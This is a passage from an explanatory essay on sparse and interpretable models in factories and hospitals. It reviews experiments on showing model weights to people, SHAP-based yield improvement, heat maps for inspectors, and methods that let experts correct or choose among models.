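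A weighted sum usually has algorithmic transparency, but nobody can simulate one with 300 weights. Heavily processed features also remove decomposability. If one feature is 0.6 × pressure − 0.5 × gas flow + 0.3 × humidity, an engineer can multiply it by its weight, but the feature doesn't correspond to anything she could adjust on the machine. Lipton added that linear models often need heavily processed features to perform as well as networks that work on nearly raw data.

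Sparsity answers only the objection that a model is too long to read. On that basis, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a review that draws on Lipton's argument, calls a sparse linear model comprehensible. But a model with four features can still be unreadable if each feature mixes dozens of readings, like the mixtures that made McGee and Dordevic's regression more accurate than deep learning. Combining readings does less harm to interpretability when the result has a physical meaning. It takes thousands of vibration readings to calculate the strength of a bearing's 80-per-second pulse, but a mechanic knows what that number measures.

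### Apartment prices with and without visible weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people do with a model's weights when they can see them. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Its shorter version used two features:

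price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The longer version kept these weights and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only that a model with two or eight features had made a prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same rounded prediction, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

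In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two were unusual. One was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Because the model adds the same amount for every bathroom, it predicted $1.5 million, compared with $0.8 million for an apartment of that size with one bathroom.

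Seeing the two weights made the model's predictions much easier to guess. Judging by the published test statistics, a random person who saw them guessed more accurately than a random person from the other groups about three times in four. People who saw eight weights were the worst at guessing the predictions, and their own price estimates were also the least accurate. Eight weights are few for a factory model, so this is a point in favour of very short models.

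On ordinary apartments, people who could see the model's two weights followed its predictions no more closely than people given a hidden model with eight features, although copying the predictions would have made them more accurate on average. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on that confidence.

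Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's big mistake. The next table estimates, from the published test statistics, how often a randomly chosen person who could not see the weights would have moved further from the $1.5 million prediction than a randomly chosen person who could. A value of 50% means that seeing the weights made no difference.

| Experiment | People compared | Change in the design | Hidden weights led to more correction |
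|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | – | 55% |
| 2 | 598 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | 60% |
| 3 | 802 | People gave their own estimates before they met the model | 50% |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | 60% |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual bathrooms | 50% |

These effects are modest but consistent. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights drew people's attention away from the apartment. This could explain why the difference was absent in the third experiment, where participants had already looked at the apartments properly, having estimated all twelve prices before they knew that a model existed. In the first two experiments, people might also have stuck too closely to their own guess of what the model would predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the difference returned in the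 fourth experiment, where participants made no such guess.

The warning helped people generally, and it removed the disadvantage of visible weights for the 726-square-foot apartment. The evidence is weaker for another invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The figure for that apartment fell from about 60% to 55%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The weights did, however, reveal the model's flaw to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who designed the unusual apartments after reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had time to study the model as a whole, whereas the participants were judging one apartment after another. A factory might therefore benefit more from having an engineer examine the weights before the model is installed than from showing them to an inspector beside every part. It may help the inspector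 more to be warned that a part is unusual, or to have to record an opinion before seeing the model's prediction.

The participants were all laypeople, paid a fixed amount regardless of accuracy. An engineer who knows her machine might spot an odd combination of readings faster than a layperson spots an odd apartment. The experiments also covered only one linear model in one domain, and rule lists or points tables could work differently. Details of the two versions may also have affected the results. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, which might have made it look crude. The longer model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which might have looked like a mistake.

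### A useful sensor is not always a cause

People learn from weights they can see. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who saw the two-feature model began to make initial estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions. Presumably they had learned from earlier apartments how much the model adds to the price for each bathroom and square foot. This knowledge helps them value apartments only to the extent that the model is right.

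The same distinction undermines Someda's claim that sparse modelling extracts causes from data. Consider again the worn pump that lowers the pressure in a chamber and sheds particles onto the wafers. The plant records the pressure but not the wear. Write W for the wear and P for the pressure, both standardised, and suppose that

P = −0.8W + other variation

particles per wafer = 20 + 10W + noise

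where the other variation and the noise have nothing to do with each other or with wear. Pressure doesn't appear in the formula for particles, so it has no effect on them. But it reflects the wear, and a regression on plenty of wafers will find

predicted particles = 20 − 8P

The weight of −8 is the effect of wear (10) multiplied by the link between wear and pressure (−0.8). If no other sensor tracks the wear, a lasso will keep pressure, and it should, because low pressure is a useful warning sign.

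An engineer who reads the −8 as a causal effect might raise the pressure by one standard deviation. The model then predicts an average of 12 particles instead of 20. The wafers still average 20, because the pump is as worn as before.

Her adjustment has also made the alarm less sensitive. Suppose the plant inspects every wafer for which the model predicts at least 30 particles. Before the adjustment, this happened whenever the pressure was at least 1.25 standard deviations below average, or for about 11% of wafers if the pressure follows a bell curve. Now the original pressure has to be at least 2.25 standard deviations below average, which happens for about 1%, so the model flags fewer wafers even though the plant makes just as many bad ones.

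Even a million more wafers would only make the estimate of −8 more precise. If the plant installed a sensor that measured the wear directly, a new regression would give wear a weight close to 10 and pressure a weight close to zero, but the engineers would have to suspect the pump first. A more general test is to raise the pressure for randomly chosen batches and leave it unchanged for the others. If the particle counts don't differ, pressure is not the cause. Engineers can use the short list of sensors to choose which experiments to run first, although correlated sensors may make even the list unstable.

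### Explaining a black-box model to improve yield

Post-hoc explanation offers another way to pick the experiments. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, tried it at a Hitachi ABB factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland, that makes transistor chips. They had records of 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 features from 200 production steps. Only one of these features had a correlation stronger than 0.25 with the yield, the share of chips that pass the final test. Their method works as follows:

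1. Train boosted trees to predict a batch's yield from all the features.
2. Divide each prediction among the features using SHAP, a method that calculates how much the prediction changes when a feature is added, averaged over the possible combinations of the other features. If the average prediction is 82 and one batch gets 74, SHAP might attribute −5 to a pressure, −4 to a gas flow and +1 to a temperature.
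3. Average the size of each feature's contributions over all batches, ignoring the signs, and add up the averages within each production step. Select the steps with the largest totals.
4. Ask the process engineers what they could change in those steps, for instance by sending batches through one machine instead of another.
5. Compare the contributions for past batches that went through each machine, and choose the option with the best average.

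The factory agreed to test two changes. Yield loss fell by 21.7% compared with the average of the earlier batches, equivalent to a drop from 10% of chips to 7.8%. When the company applied the method to a different chip, yield loss fell by 51.3%.

This is better evidence about causes than any list of weights, because the factory made the changes and measured what happened. The SHAP values alone would not have been enough, because a black-box model of the worn pump would rely on pressure just as the regression does, and SHAP would attribute the effect of wear to pressure. The 21.7% compares the factory with its own past, so other changes there might have contributed to it.

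Senoner and colleagues also point out that a machine may cause trouble only for batches that pass through a particular machine in another step. Boosted trees can find such combinations by themselves, but a sparse regression can use them only if someone supplies them as features. The 3,614 features form 6.5 million pairs, far too many to test reliably on 1,197 batches unless someone narrows them down first.

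A black box can be used to improve a readable model instead of replacing it. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), written by the makers of IBM's toolkit of explanation methods, describes a chip manufacturer that wanted to estimate quality during etching. Its engineers were comfortable reading decision trees, so the toolkit's makers used an accurate neural network to guide the fitting of a small tree, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The most important features were certain pressures, certain acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. Here too, the explanation was tested by changing the process, although the toolkit's makers had an interest in a good result.

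More recent work uses explanations to recommend settings. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) selects features with SHAP, then uses ICE (individual conditional expectation) plots to give the plant's experts the best control range for each. An ICE plot takes one sample, changes one feature while holding the rest fixed, and shows how the model's prediction changes. This format is convenient for operators, but it can lead to the same mistake as the weight of −8. For the worn pump, the plot would show predicted particles falling as the pressure rises, so an operator following it would set the pressure high. Only trial runs at the recommended settings can show whether the product improves along with the prediction.

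### Inspectors with heat maps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of controlled experiment that is still needed for Sandia's inspection system. At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, 48 workers each judged the same 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. All the workers saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas. In a similar experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one.

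In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good cases that people passed and the share of bad cases they caught.

| Task | Measure | Score only | Score and heat map | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Circuit boards | Defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Circuit boards | Correct verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
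| Circuit boards | Wrong verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| X-rays | Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays | Lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| X-rays | Correct verdicts followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| X-rays | Wrong verdicts overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heat map raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points without slowing them down. They took about five seconds per board. Nineteen of the 26 had a higher balanced accuracy than the software alone. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with laypeople from Mechanical Turk, the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points.

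Most of the benefit came from following the software when it was right. It classified 195 of the 200 boards correctly, and workers who saw only a score wrongly overruled it on about 13 of these, compared with three for workers with a heat map. Of the five boards it got wrong, workers without the map corrected 4.3 on average and workers with it corrected 4.8. The radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer wrong verdicts than those without. That result also rests on only five wrong verdicts, so it may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations help experts catch errors.

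The "black box" software in the factory experiment used a standard image-similarity formula, not a neural network, to compare each photograph with 200 photographs of good boards. The experiment therefore shows the value of adding a map to a score, but doesn't compare a readable model with an unreadable one. It is still relevant to sparse coding, whose heat maps also mark where a part differs from good ones. The X-ray software was a 121-layer neural network whose maps came from a post-hoc method, and those maps also improved balanced accuracy. A buyer who mainly wants such maps therefore has little reason to insist on sparse coding.

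Heat maps may have succeeded where visible weights failed because they direct attention to the case itself. A worker who sees a bright spot can compare that part of the board with the faultless one, much as the warning in the apartment experiment made people look at the bathrooms. People reading a table of weights have to do arithmetic, which takes their attention away from the case.

In this experiment, 14% of the boards were defective, a much higher share than in a normal shift. When only one board in a thousand is defective, inspectors may get used to approving everything, and a map could either make them more alert or be ignored too. Siemens also funded one of the researchers, though the researchers state in their paper that the funders had no control over the work.

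### When people and software do better together

The Siemens workers with heat maps slightly outperformed the software, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

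For a factory, this means that a modestly accurate sparse model could help expert inspectors, but letting inspectors overrule a detector much better than they are may make the results worse. The plant can find out by testing the inspectors alone, the software alone and the two together on the same parts. Many trials don't test the software alone, so they can show that inspectors do better with help, but not whether the two together do better than the software alone.

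In a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots, and extract their results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The gains over people alone were larger in studies where the AI gave explanations. The combination also did better relative to the stronger partner when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Sandia's inspectors divide the work in a somewhat similar way, with software searching the images and a person judging what it finds.

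These are associations between studies that differ in many other ways, so they don't prove that explanations or a division of labour caused the gains. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, the kinds of software closest to sparse modelling. The 2024 analysis is therefore the better guide for a factory, even though it covers many tasks unlike inspection.

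European law gives companies a reason to care about human oversight even where it doesn't improve accuracy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it.

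Ordinary factory inspection does not appear to fall under this article. The Act's high-risk category covers listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Software that only sorts wafers or ceiling tiles by quality fits neither description. It could become high-risk if the factory also used it to evaluate its inspectors' work, because monitoring and evaluating workers is one of the listed uses.

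## How people correct a sparse model or add knowledge to it

Overruling the model on one wafer doesn't change the model, so it will make the same mistake on the next wafer with similar readings. To prevent that, someone has to change the model or how the engineers fit it. There are several ways to do this with a short model.

### What each change does to the fit

People can propose a new feature by adding a column to the table. An engineer who suspects that sudden heating damages wafers can calculate the largest temperature jump for each wafer and check whether the lasso selects it. A few useless features do little harm, because the lasso's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

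A person can mark a feature as relevant or irrelevant by giving it its own λ. In the earlier example with four uncorrelated sensors, λ was 0.5, which reduced the third sensor's weight from its least-squares value of 0.4 to zero. An engineer who knows that this sensor matters could lower its λ to 0.1, which would give it a weight of 0.3. An infinite λ removes a feature permanently.

She can also set a weight's sign or size in advance. If more vibration can't make a pump safer, she can require vibration's weight to be zero or higher, and coordinate descent then replaces any negative result with zero. Knowing a weight's sign can reduce the number of samples needed, as it did in the noise-free search for 20 relevant features. If an experiment has already measured a feature's weight, she can subtract that feature's contribution from every outcome and fit the other weights to what remains.

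Removing a rule or a sensor takes more care. If she deletes it and leaves the rest alone, the remaining weights no longer suit the data, because the algorithm fitted them together with the deleted one. But refitting can undo her correction. In the example of the two neighbouring thermometers, the lasso gave the first a weight of 0.5 and the second zero. If she removes the first and refits, the second gets 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, so temperature is back in the model. That is fine if she removed the first thermometer because it was broken, but not if she removed it because she had decided that temperature was misleading.

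The engineers can also intervene in two ways without changing the fitting problem. They can ask for many near-best models and choose among them, or they can overrule individual decisions. Overruling a decision affects later fits only if they add the corrected decision to the training data.

An engineer can review every weight in a four-weight model and refit it in seconds. The boosted trees that Tanna and colleagues trained have up to 19,000 end points, and no single number represents the third sensor, so she would have nothing specific to correct.

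### Treating an opinion as evidence

An engineer who believes that a sensor matters may be mistaken, so forcing the model to keep it could be too strong. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, treat her belief as evidence instead. In their version of sparse regression, each feature starts with a 30% probability of being relevant. An irrelevant feature has a weight of exactly zero, and a relevant one has a weight drawn from a bell curve around zero. The data raise or lower each probability, and then the expert's opinion changes it again:

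new odds = odds from the data × strength of the expert's evidence

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The strength is 1 if the expert knows nothing about the feature, above 1 if her knowledge supports it, and below 1 if her knowledge counts against it.

If an expert bases her opinion on the model's output, adding that opinion to the model counts the same data twice. Suppose the 70 training wafers give humidity an 80% probability of being relevant, or odds of 4 to 1. The software shows this figure to an engineer who knows nothing about humidity, and she trusts it and gives 80% as her own estimate. If the software treats her answer as independent evidence with a strength of 4, it multiplies the odds by 4 to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If humidity only looked relevant because of a coincidence in those wafers, her answer has reinforced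 the mistake.

Daee and colleagues correct for this by dividing the odds of her answer by the odds she saw. An answer of 80% then has a strength of 4 / 4 = 1 and changes nothing. If she answers 90%, the strength is 9 / 4 = 2.25, and the software's estimate becomes 90% instead of the 97% it would reach by counting the data twice. The correction assumes that people follow the rules of probability exactly when they combine what they see with what they know.

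They tested the method on reviews of kitchen products from Amazon. The model predicted each review's rating, from one to five stars, from the presence of 824 words and phrases, and learned from only 500 reviews. Forty-eight students and researchers used sliders to estimate how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant, and the analysis covered 45 of these participants. The sliders started at zero for 23 of them and at the model's estimates for the other 22.

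| Model | Mean squared error on 4,649 new reviews |
|---|---|
| No human feedback | 1.835 |
| Feedback from people who did not see the model's estimates | 1.749 |
| Feedback from people who saw them, uncorrected | 1.744 |
| The same feedback, corrected | 1.705 |

The feedback helped in both groups, and the correction improved the predictions for all 22 people whose answers it adjusted. Without the correction, double counting wasted about 30% of the improvement their answers could have brought. Even so, the typical error fell only from 1.35 stars to 1.31.

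The correction may also remove some real knowledge. People who had not seen the model's estimates still gave answers that correlated with them at 0.33, presumably because anyone can guess that "disappointed" matters in a review. For people who had seen the estimates, the correction reduced the correlation from 0.46 to about zero, well below that 0.33. Ten of the 22 said they had not paid much attention to the estimates, but the method adjusted their answers as if they had. All the results come from one random division of the reviews, so they show that the benefit was consistent across people, but not whether it would hold on other data sets.

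In an earlier paper, *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (2016), the group also used expert knowledge to supplement a small data set and allowed for unreliable experts. A factory without such software could ask its engineers for their opinions before showing them any results. This avoids counting the same evidence twice as long as the engineers have not already studied the same wafers, but in a plant with ten known defects they probably have.

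### Clinicians who graded a model's rules

Rules can be easier for experts to judge than weights, because each rule describes a recognisable group of cases. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, used this to check a model of deaths in intensive care. Their data covered 24,508 patients at a Boston hospital, with 17 features such as age, heart rate and a score for how conscious the patient was. The method works as follows:

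1. Use RuleFit to learn rules that predict death. It selected 126.
2. Show experts the patients that each rule describes, without their actual death rate, and ask how their risk compares with that of all patients, on a five-point scale.
3. Rank the rules by the experts' average answer, rank them again by the actual death rate, and calculate the difference between the two ranks for each rule.
4. Investigate the rules with the largest differences.
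5. Refit the model with a heavier penalty on those rules, or without them.

Fifteen clinicians took an average of 41 minutes each to grade all 126 rules. Their grades broadly followed the actual death rates, but some of the disagreements revealed faults in the data. One rule described patients with very low consciousness scores, who died less often than the clinicians expected. The hospital's database recorded the lowest possible score for anyone with a breathing tube, because staff could not test their responses. Among patients with low scores, 19% of those with a tube died, compared with 28% of those without.

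Another fault involved the amount of oxygen in the blood relative to the air the patient breathed. The clinicians took a high value as a good sign, but some patients with high values died more often than expected. This measurement was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Two of the rules split patients just above that number, so they mostly separated patients with a real measurement from those without one. Doctors tended to take the measurement in patients with breathing tubes. Among patients above the split, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The model was using the measurement as a stand-in for a breathing tube, which was not among its features.

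Sometimes the clinicians were wrong. They overestimated how much being over 80 raised the risk for patients otherwise in fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood. A large difference in rank is therefore a reason to investigate a rule, but it does not show whether the data or the experts are wrong.

For the refit, Gennatas and colleagues give a version of the lasso's penalty that depends on the disagreement:

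λ Σ (difference in rank / spread of the experts' answers) × |weight|

The spread is the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers. A rule with a difference of 30 ranks has a penalty factor of 60 if the spread is 0.5 but 30 if it is 1, so the clinicians have less influence when they disagree. For their main tests, Gennatas and colleagues used the simpler option of dropping the rules with the largest differences.

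Dropping the rules on which clinicians and data disagreed made predictions worse for other patients from the same database, but improved them after the database's managers had recoded many of the values, and for new patients from the following four years. When tested on the recoded data, the model without these rules came close to its best performance with about 400 training patients, while the model with all the rules needed about 800. Dropping more rules, to leave only the 53 with the closest agreement, lowered accuracy. Models both trained and tested on the recoded data gained nothing from the clinicians' input.

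The figure of 400 patients is a limited guide for a factory because the smaller samples were used only to refit the rules' weights. RuleFit had already found the rules using data from about 17,000 patients, and the comparison with the clinicians relied on accurate death rates for each group. With 70 wafers and seven defects, the plant's engineers couldn't reliably measure a defect rate for each rule, so they would have to decide which rules to keep based largely on their own opinions.

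Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, repeated the method with 25 clinicians and 46 rules to predict when staff could successfully remove a child's breathing tube. In the unit that supplied the training data, the AUC was 81.7% without expert input and 81.4% with it. In a second unit, expert input raised the AUC from 79.1% to 79.9%. Digitale and colleagues call this gain small and unlikely to matter clinically. It is also the best result from seven versions of the expert model, and they had no separate data for choosing among them.

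The rule with the largest disagreement covered children who had spent 12 hours on a ventilator. None of the matching cases in the training data led to a successful removal 12 hours later, but the experts rated these children's chances as good. The success rate was 20% in later data from the same unit and 40% in the second unit, so the experts were right to doubt the zero rate in the training data. However, Digitale and colleagues suspect that the experts were also too optimistic because the children had been on the ventilator for only a short time.

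### Redrawing a curve

A generalised additive model lets a person correct more detail than a weighted sum does. It replaces each weight with a curve:

score = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each curve shows how one feature changes the score across that feature's range. Because the model only adds the curves up, an expert can redraw one without affecting the others. GAM Changer, a program that Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability, Then What?*, lets people flatten, smooth or delete part of a curve with a mouse. It shows how the edit changes accuracy and which kinds of patient it affects, and it records every edit so that others can review or reverse it.

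Wang and colleagues used the program with a physician to edit a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia, trained on 14,199 patients. The model gave people over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, perhaps because the training data included so few people over 100. The researchers and the physician raised the predicted risk for this group to match that of slightly younger patients. The edit changed the prediction for two of the 5,000 patients they used to check it, both for the worse. The program also showed that most of the people affected were women, who live longer on average.

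They then removed the effect of asthma, which the model had associated with a lower risk of death. The association was real, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients sooner and more intensively. The original curve may have correctly predicted who would die under that treatment, but it would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needed the treatment.

For the wafer plant with the worn pump, the same reasoning can justify leaving the model alone. An engineer who learns that low pressure doesn't cause particles would be right to delete pressure from a model that recommends pressure settings, but not from one that warns of bad wafers, because pressure is the plant's only sign of wear and accounted for 64% of the variation in particles due to wear.

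An accuracy display can't settle such questions. If the test patients received the same care as the training patients, removing the asthma effect will look like a mistake even when it would save lives. A harmful edit to a rarely used part of a curve may barely change the measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues also checked their edits on patients from the training data, which is a weak test.

Experts can also disagree about the right edit. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model that predicted people with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay a loan than people with a little debt. Five thought this made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one to keep the relationship between debt and predicted repayment going in a single direction and the other to avoid penalising people for having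 no debt. Wang and colleagues warn that the program's safeguards can't stop users from overfitting, adding bias or manipulating the predictions, and they don't test whether the edited models led to better decisions.

### Choosing among models that fit equally well

Choosing a ready-made model is less risky than redrawing one, because every candidate already fits the data well. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every sparse decision tree whose loss is within a chosen distance of the best. Users can then search these trees for, say, the five smallest with accuracy above 70%.

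Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022) added a visual display, *TimberTrek*, for browsing these trees. On the Florida court records, they found 1,365 trees with a loss at most 5% above the lowest. All of them used the number of earlier offences, but 33 used neither age nor sex. A court that objected to those two features could pick one of the 33 and get almost the same accuracy on these data, though the remaining features may still carry some information about age. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with an imaginary data scientist, so the example doesn't show whether real users choose well.

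Choosing a model from the collection doesn't widen the earlier margin between training and true error, because that margin covers every model in the collection. But it doesn't cover a model whose curve someone redraws after seeing the results, since that model may lie outside the collection.

How much choice people have depends on the data. In the TreeFARMS experiments, a data set of votes in the US Congress had only one near-best tree. With 70 wafers, there could be thousands, many of which would fit coincidences. The choice would then depend mostly on the engineers' knowledge, whether or not it was sound. Finding all the near-best trees can also take enormous amounts of memory and time. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster approximation that regularly recovers nearly all of them.

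Regression with correlated sensors involves a similar choice. *Clustering and Representative Selection for High-Dimensional Data with Human-in-the-Loop* presents HITL-CARS, which groups strongly correlated variables and fits a regression to a few representatives at the same time. Users study the groups and give advice, which the method uses to repeat the analysis. An engineer would see the two thermometers grouped together and could ask for the one that is easier to maintain, though the model would lose the benefit of averaging them.

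In simulations, the automatic part of HITL-CARS identified relevant variables better than two methods that group and select them in separate steps. This supports the grouping method but doesn't measure the value of the human advice. The full procedure was tested on real data in an analysis of brain regions associated with symptoms of depression, where nobody knows the correct answer.

### Control that changes little

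People may value being able to change a model even if their changes don't improve it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants forecast students' test scores and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use their own judgement or a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three-quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. In a second experiment, about as many people chose the model when the limit was two points as when it was ten.

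The participants who could adjust the forecasts did better overall because more of them used the model, which was better than their own judgement, not because their adjustments helped. A factory could apply this finding by letting inspectors move a predicted risk by two percentage points. With a threshold of 25%, this could change the decision only for parts with a predicted risk between 23% and 27%, and it might persuade inspectors to follow the model for the rest. But managers could not then cite the inspectors' control as evidence that people were catching the model's mistakes. If the model were worse than the inspectors, letting them adjust its predictions would worsen the results by encouraging them to use it.

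*Human Integration in AI* (Kornowicz, 2025), a dissertation at Paderborn University, distinguishes between letting users adjust a system and involving other experts in its development. In one of its experiments, Kornowicz and Kirsten Thommes told people how the developers had chosen a model's features. Most preferred a combination of expert and algorithm, followed by an expert alone and then an algorithm alone. But when the researchers assigned the methods at random, people followed the model's advice equally often in all three groups. Letting people choose the method made no difference either.

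Advertising that experts helped to build a model could therefore win a vendor customers without changing how much anyone relies on the model. Experts may still be worth involving because they may make the model more accurate, but that has to be tested on its predictions.

### Does the benefit come from sparsity or from the experts?

People can also build some of the same knowledge into black-box models. For example, an engineer can require that boosted trees never lower a pump's predicted risk as its vibration rises. The software then rejects any split that would give higher vibration a lower score, and limits later splits so that they can't reverse the order. The engineer can be sure the rule holds without reading the hundreds of trees. The plant therefore has little reason to prefer a sparse model just to include knowledge that people can state in advance.

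A readable model is more useful for finding errors that nobody expected. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same program, reports that XGBoost, a random forest and the additive model predicted pneumonia deaths about equally well, with AUCs of 85.0%, 84.5% and 85.3%. All three also predicted a sudden drop in risk after the age of 100, but the drop was harder to detect in the two black boxes. An analyst who thought to plot their predictions against age could find it and then forbid it with a constraint. The additive model's curve for age is visible from the start.

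This advantage comes from being able to inspect one part of a model at a time, which does not require the model to be sparse. The pneumonia model has 46 features, and a model of sepsis in children that Wang and colleagues edited in the same way has 90. Their physician could correct the effect of body temperature without first understanding the other 89. A sparse model has fewer curves or rules, so checking all of them takes less work.

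Gennatas and colleagues' 126 rules are also too many to take in as one model, but the clinicians only had to judge them one by one. They compared their expectations with the patients' actual death rates, not with the model's predictions. The rules therefore exposed faults in the data, which would have affected any model trained on them. A hospital could correct the consciousness scores and then train boosted trees or a pretrained model on the corrected data. It would need a rule-based model only if it wanted to penalise particular rules afterwards.

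Engineers at ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing chip patterns, produced more direct evidence for the experts' contribution. Gkorou, Larrañaga and colleagues, in *Get a Human-In-The-Loop*, wanted to predict overlay, the precision in nanometres with which a machine prints a pattern on a wafer. They had about 2,000 wafers with 60 measurements each, and selected 30 of about 350 features. Their software draws the measurements as points on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and an expert tries to explain the clusters:

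1. On the first map, the points clustered by wafer. The experts recognised that a distortion in one layer carries through to the layers above it, so they added the overlay of an earlier layer and the average for each cluster.
2. The software removed this known effect and redrew the map. The clusters now matched eight machine settings, so the experts added the average overlay for each setting.
3. The last map showed that errors depended on the position on the wafer, and the experts added the expected error at each position.

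They used about 10% of the data to design these features and kept the rest for fitting and testing the models, which limits the double counting that Daee and colleagues warn about. With the original features, a linear model could not capture the main influences on overlay, while a random forest captured many of them. Accuracy rose as the experts added features, and by the end each model explained roughly 60% of the variation.

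The experts' features improved both the black box and the linear model, so the benefit did not depend on having a simple model. With these features, ASML's engineers could use the linear model without losing much accuracy. The linear model was a form of ridge regression, so the only sparsity came from the earlier selection of 30. It is unclear how Gkorou and colleagues divided the data for testing. If measurements from one wafer appeared in both the training and test sets, the wafer averages would make both models look more accurate than they would be on new wafers.

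The chemists who reduced their models to a few features left the same question open, because they never gave the neural network the features they had picked. To separate the effect of the engineers' input from that of sparsity, a plant could ask its engineers for features, signs and suspicious readings, and record how long this takes them. It could then fit a lasso and a set of boosted trees, each with and without this input, and test all four models on later wafers. If the input helped both kinds of model equally, the plant should keep asking its engineers but could choose the model on other grounds. If it helped the lasso more, or if the engineers found faults only while reading the lasso's weights, that would be evidence that the sparse form itself was useful.
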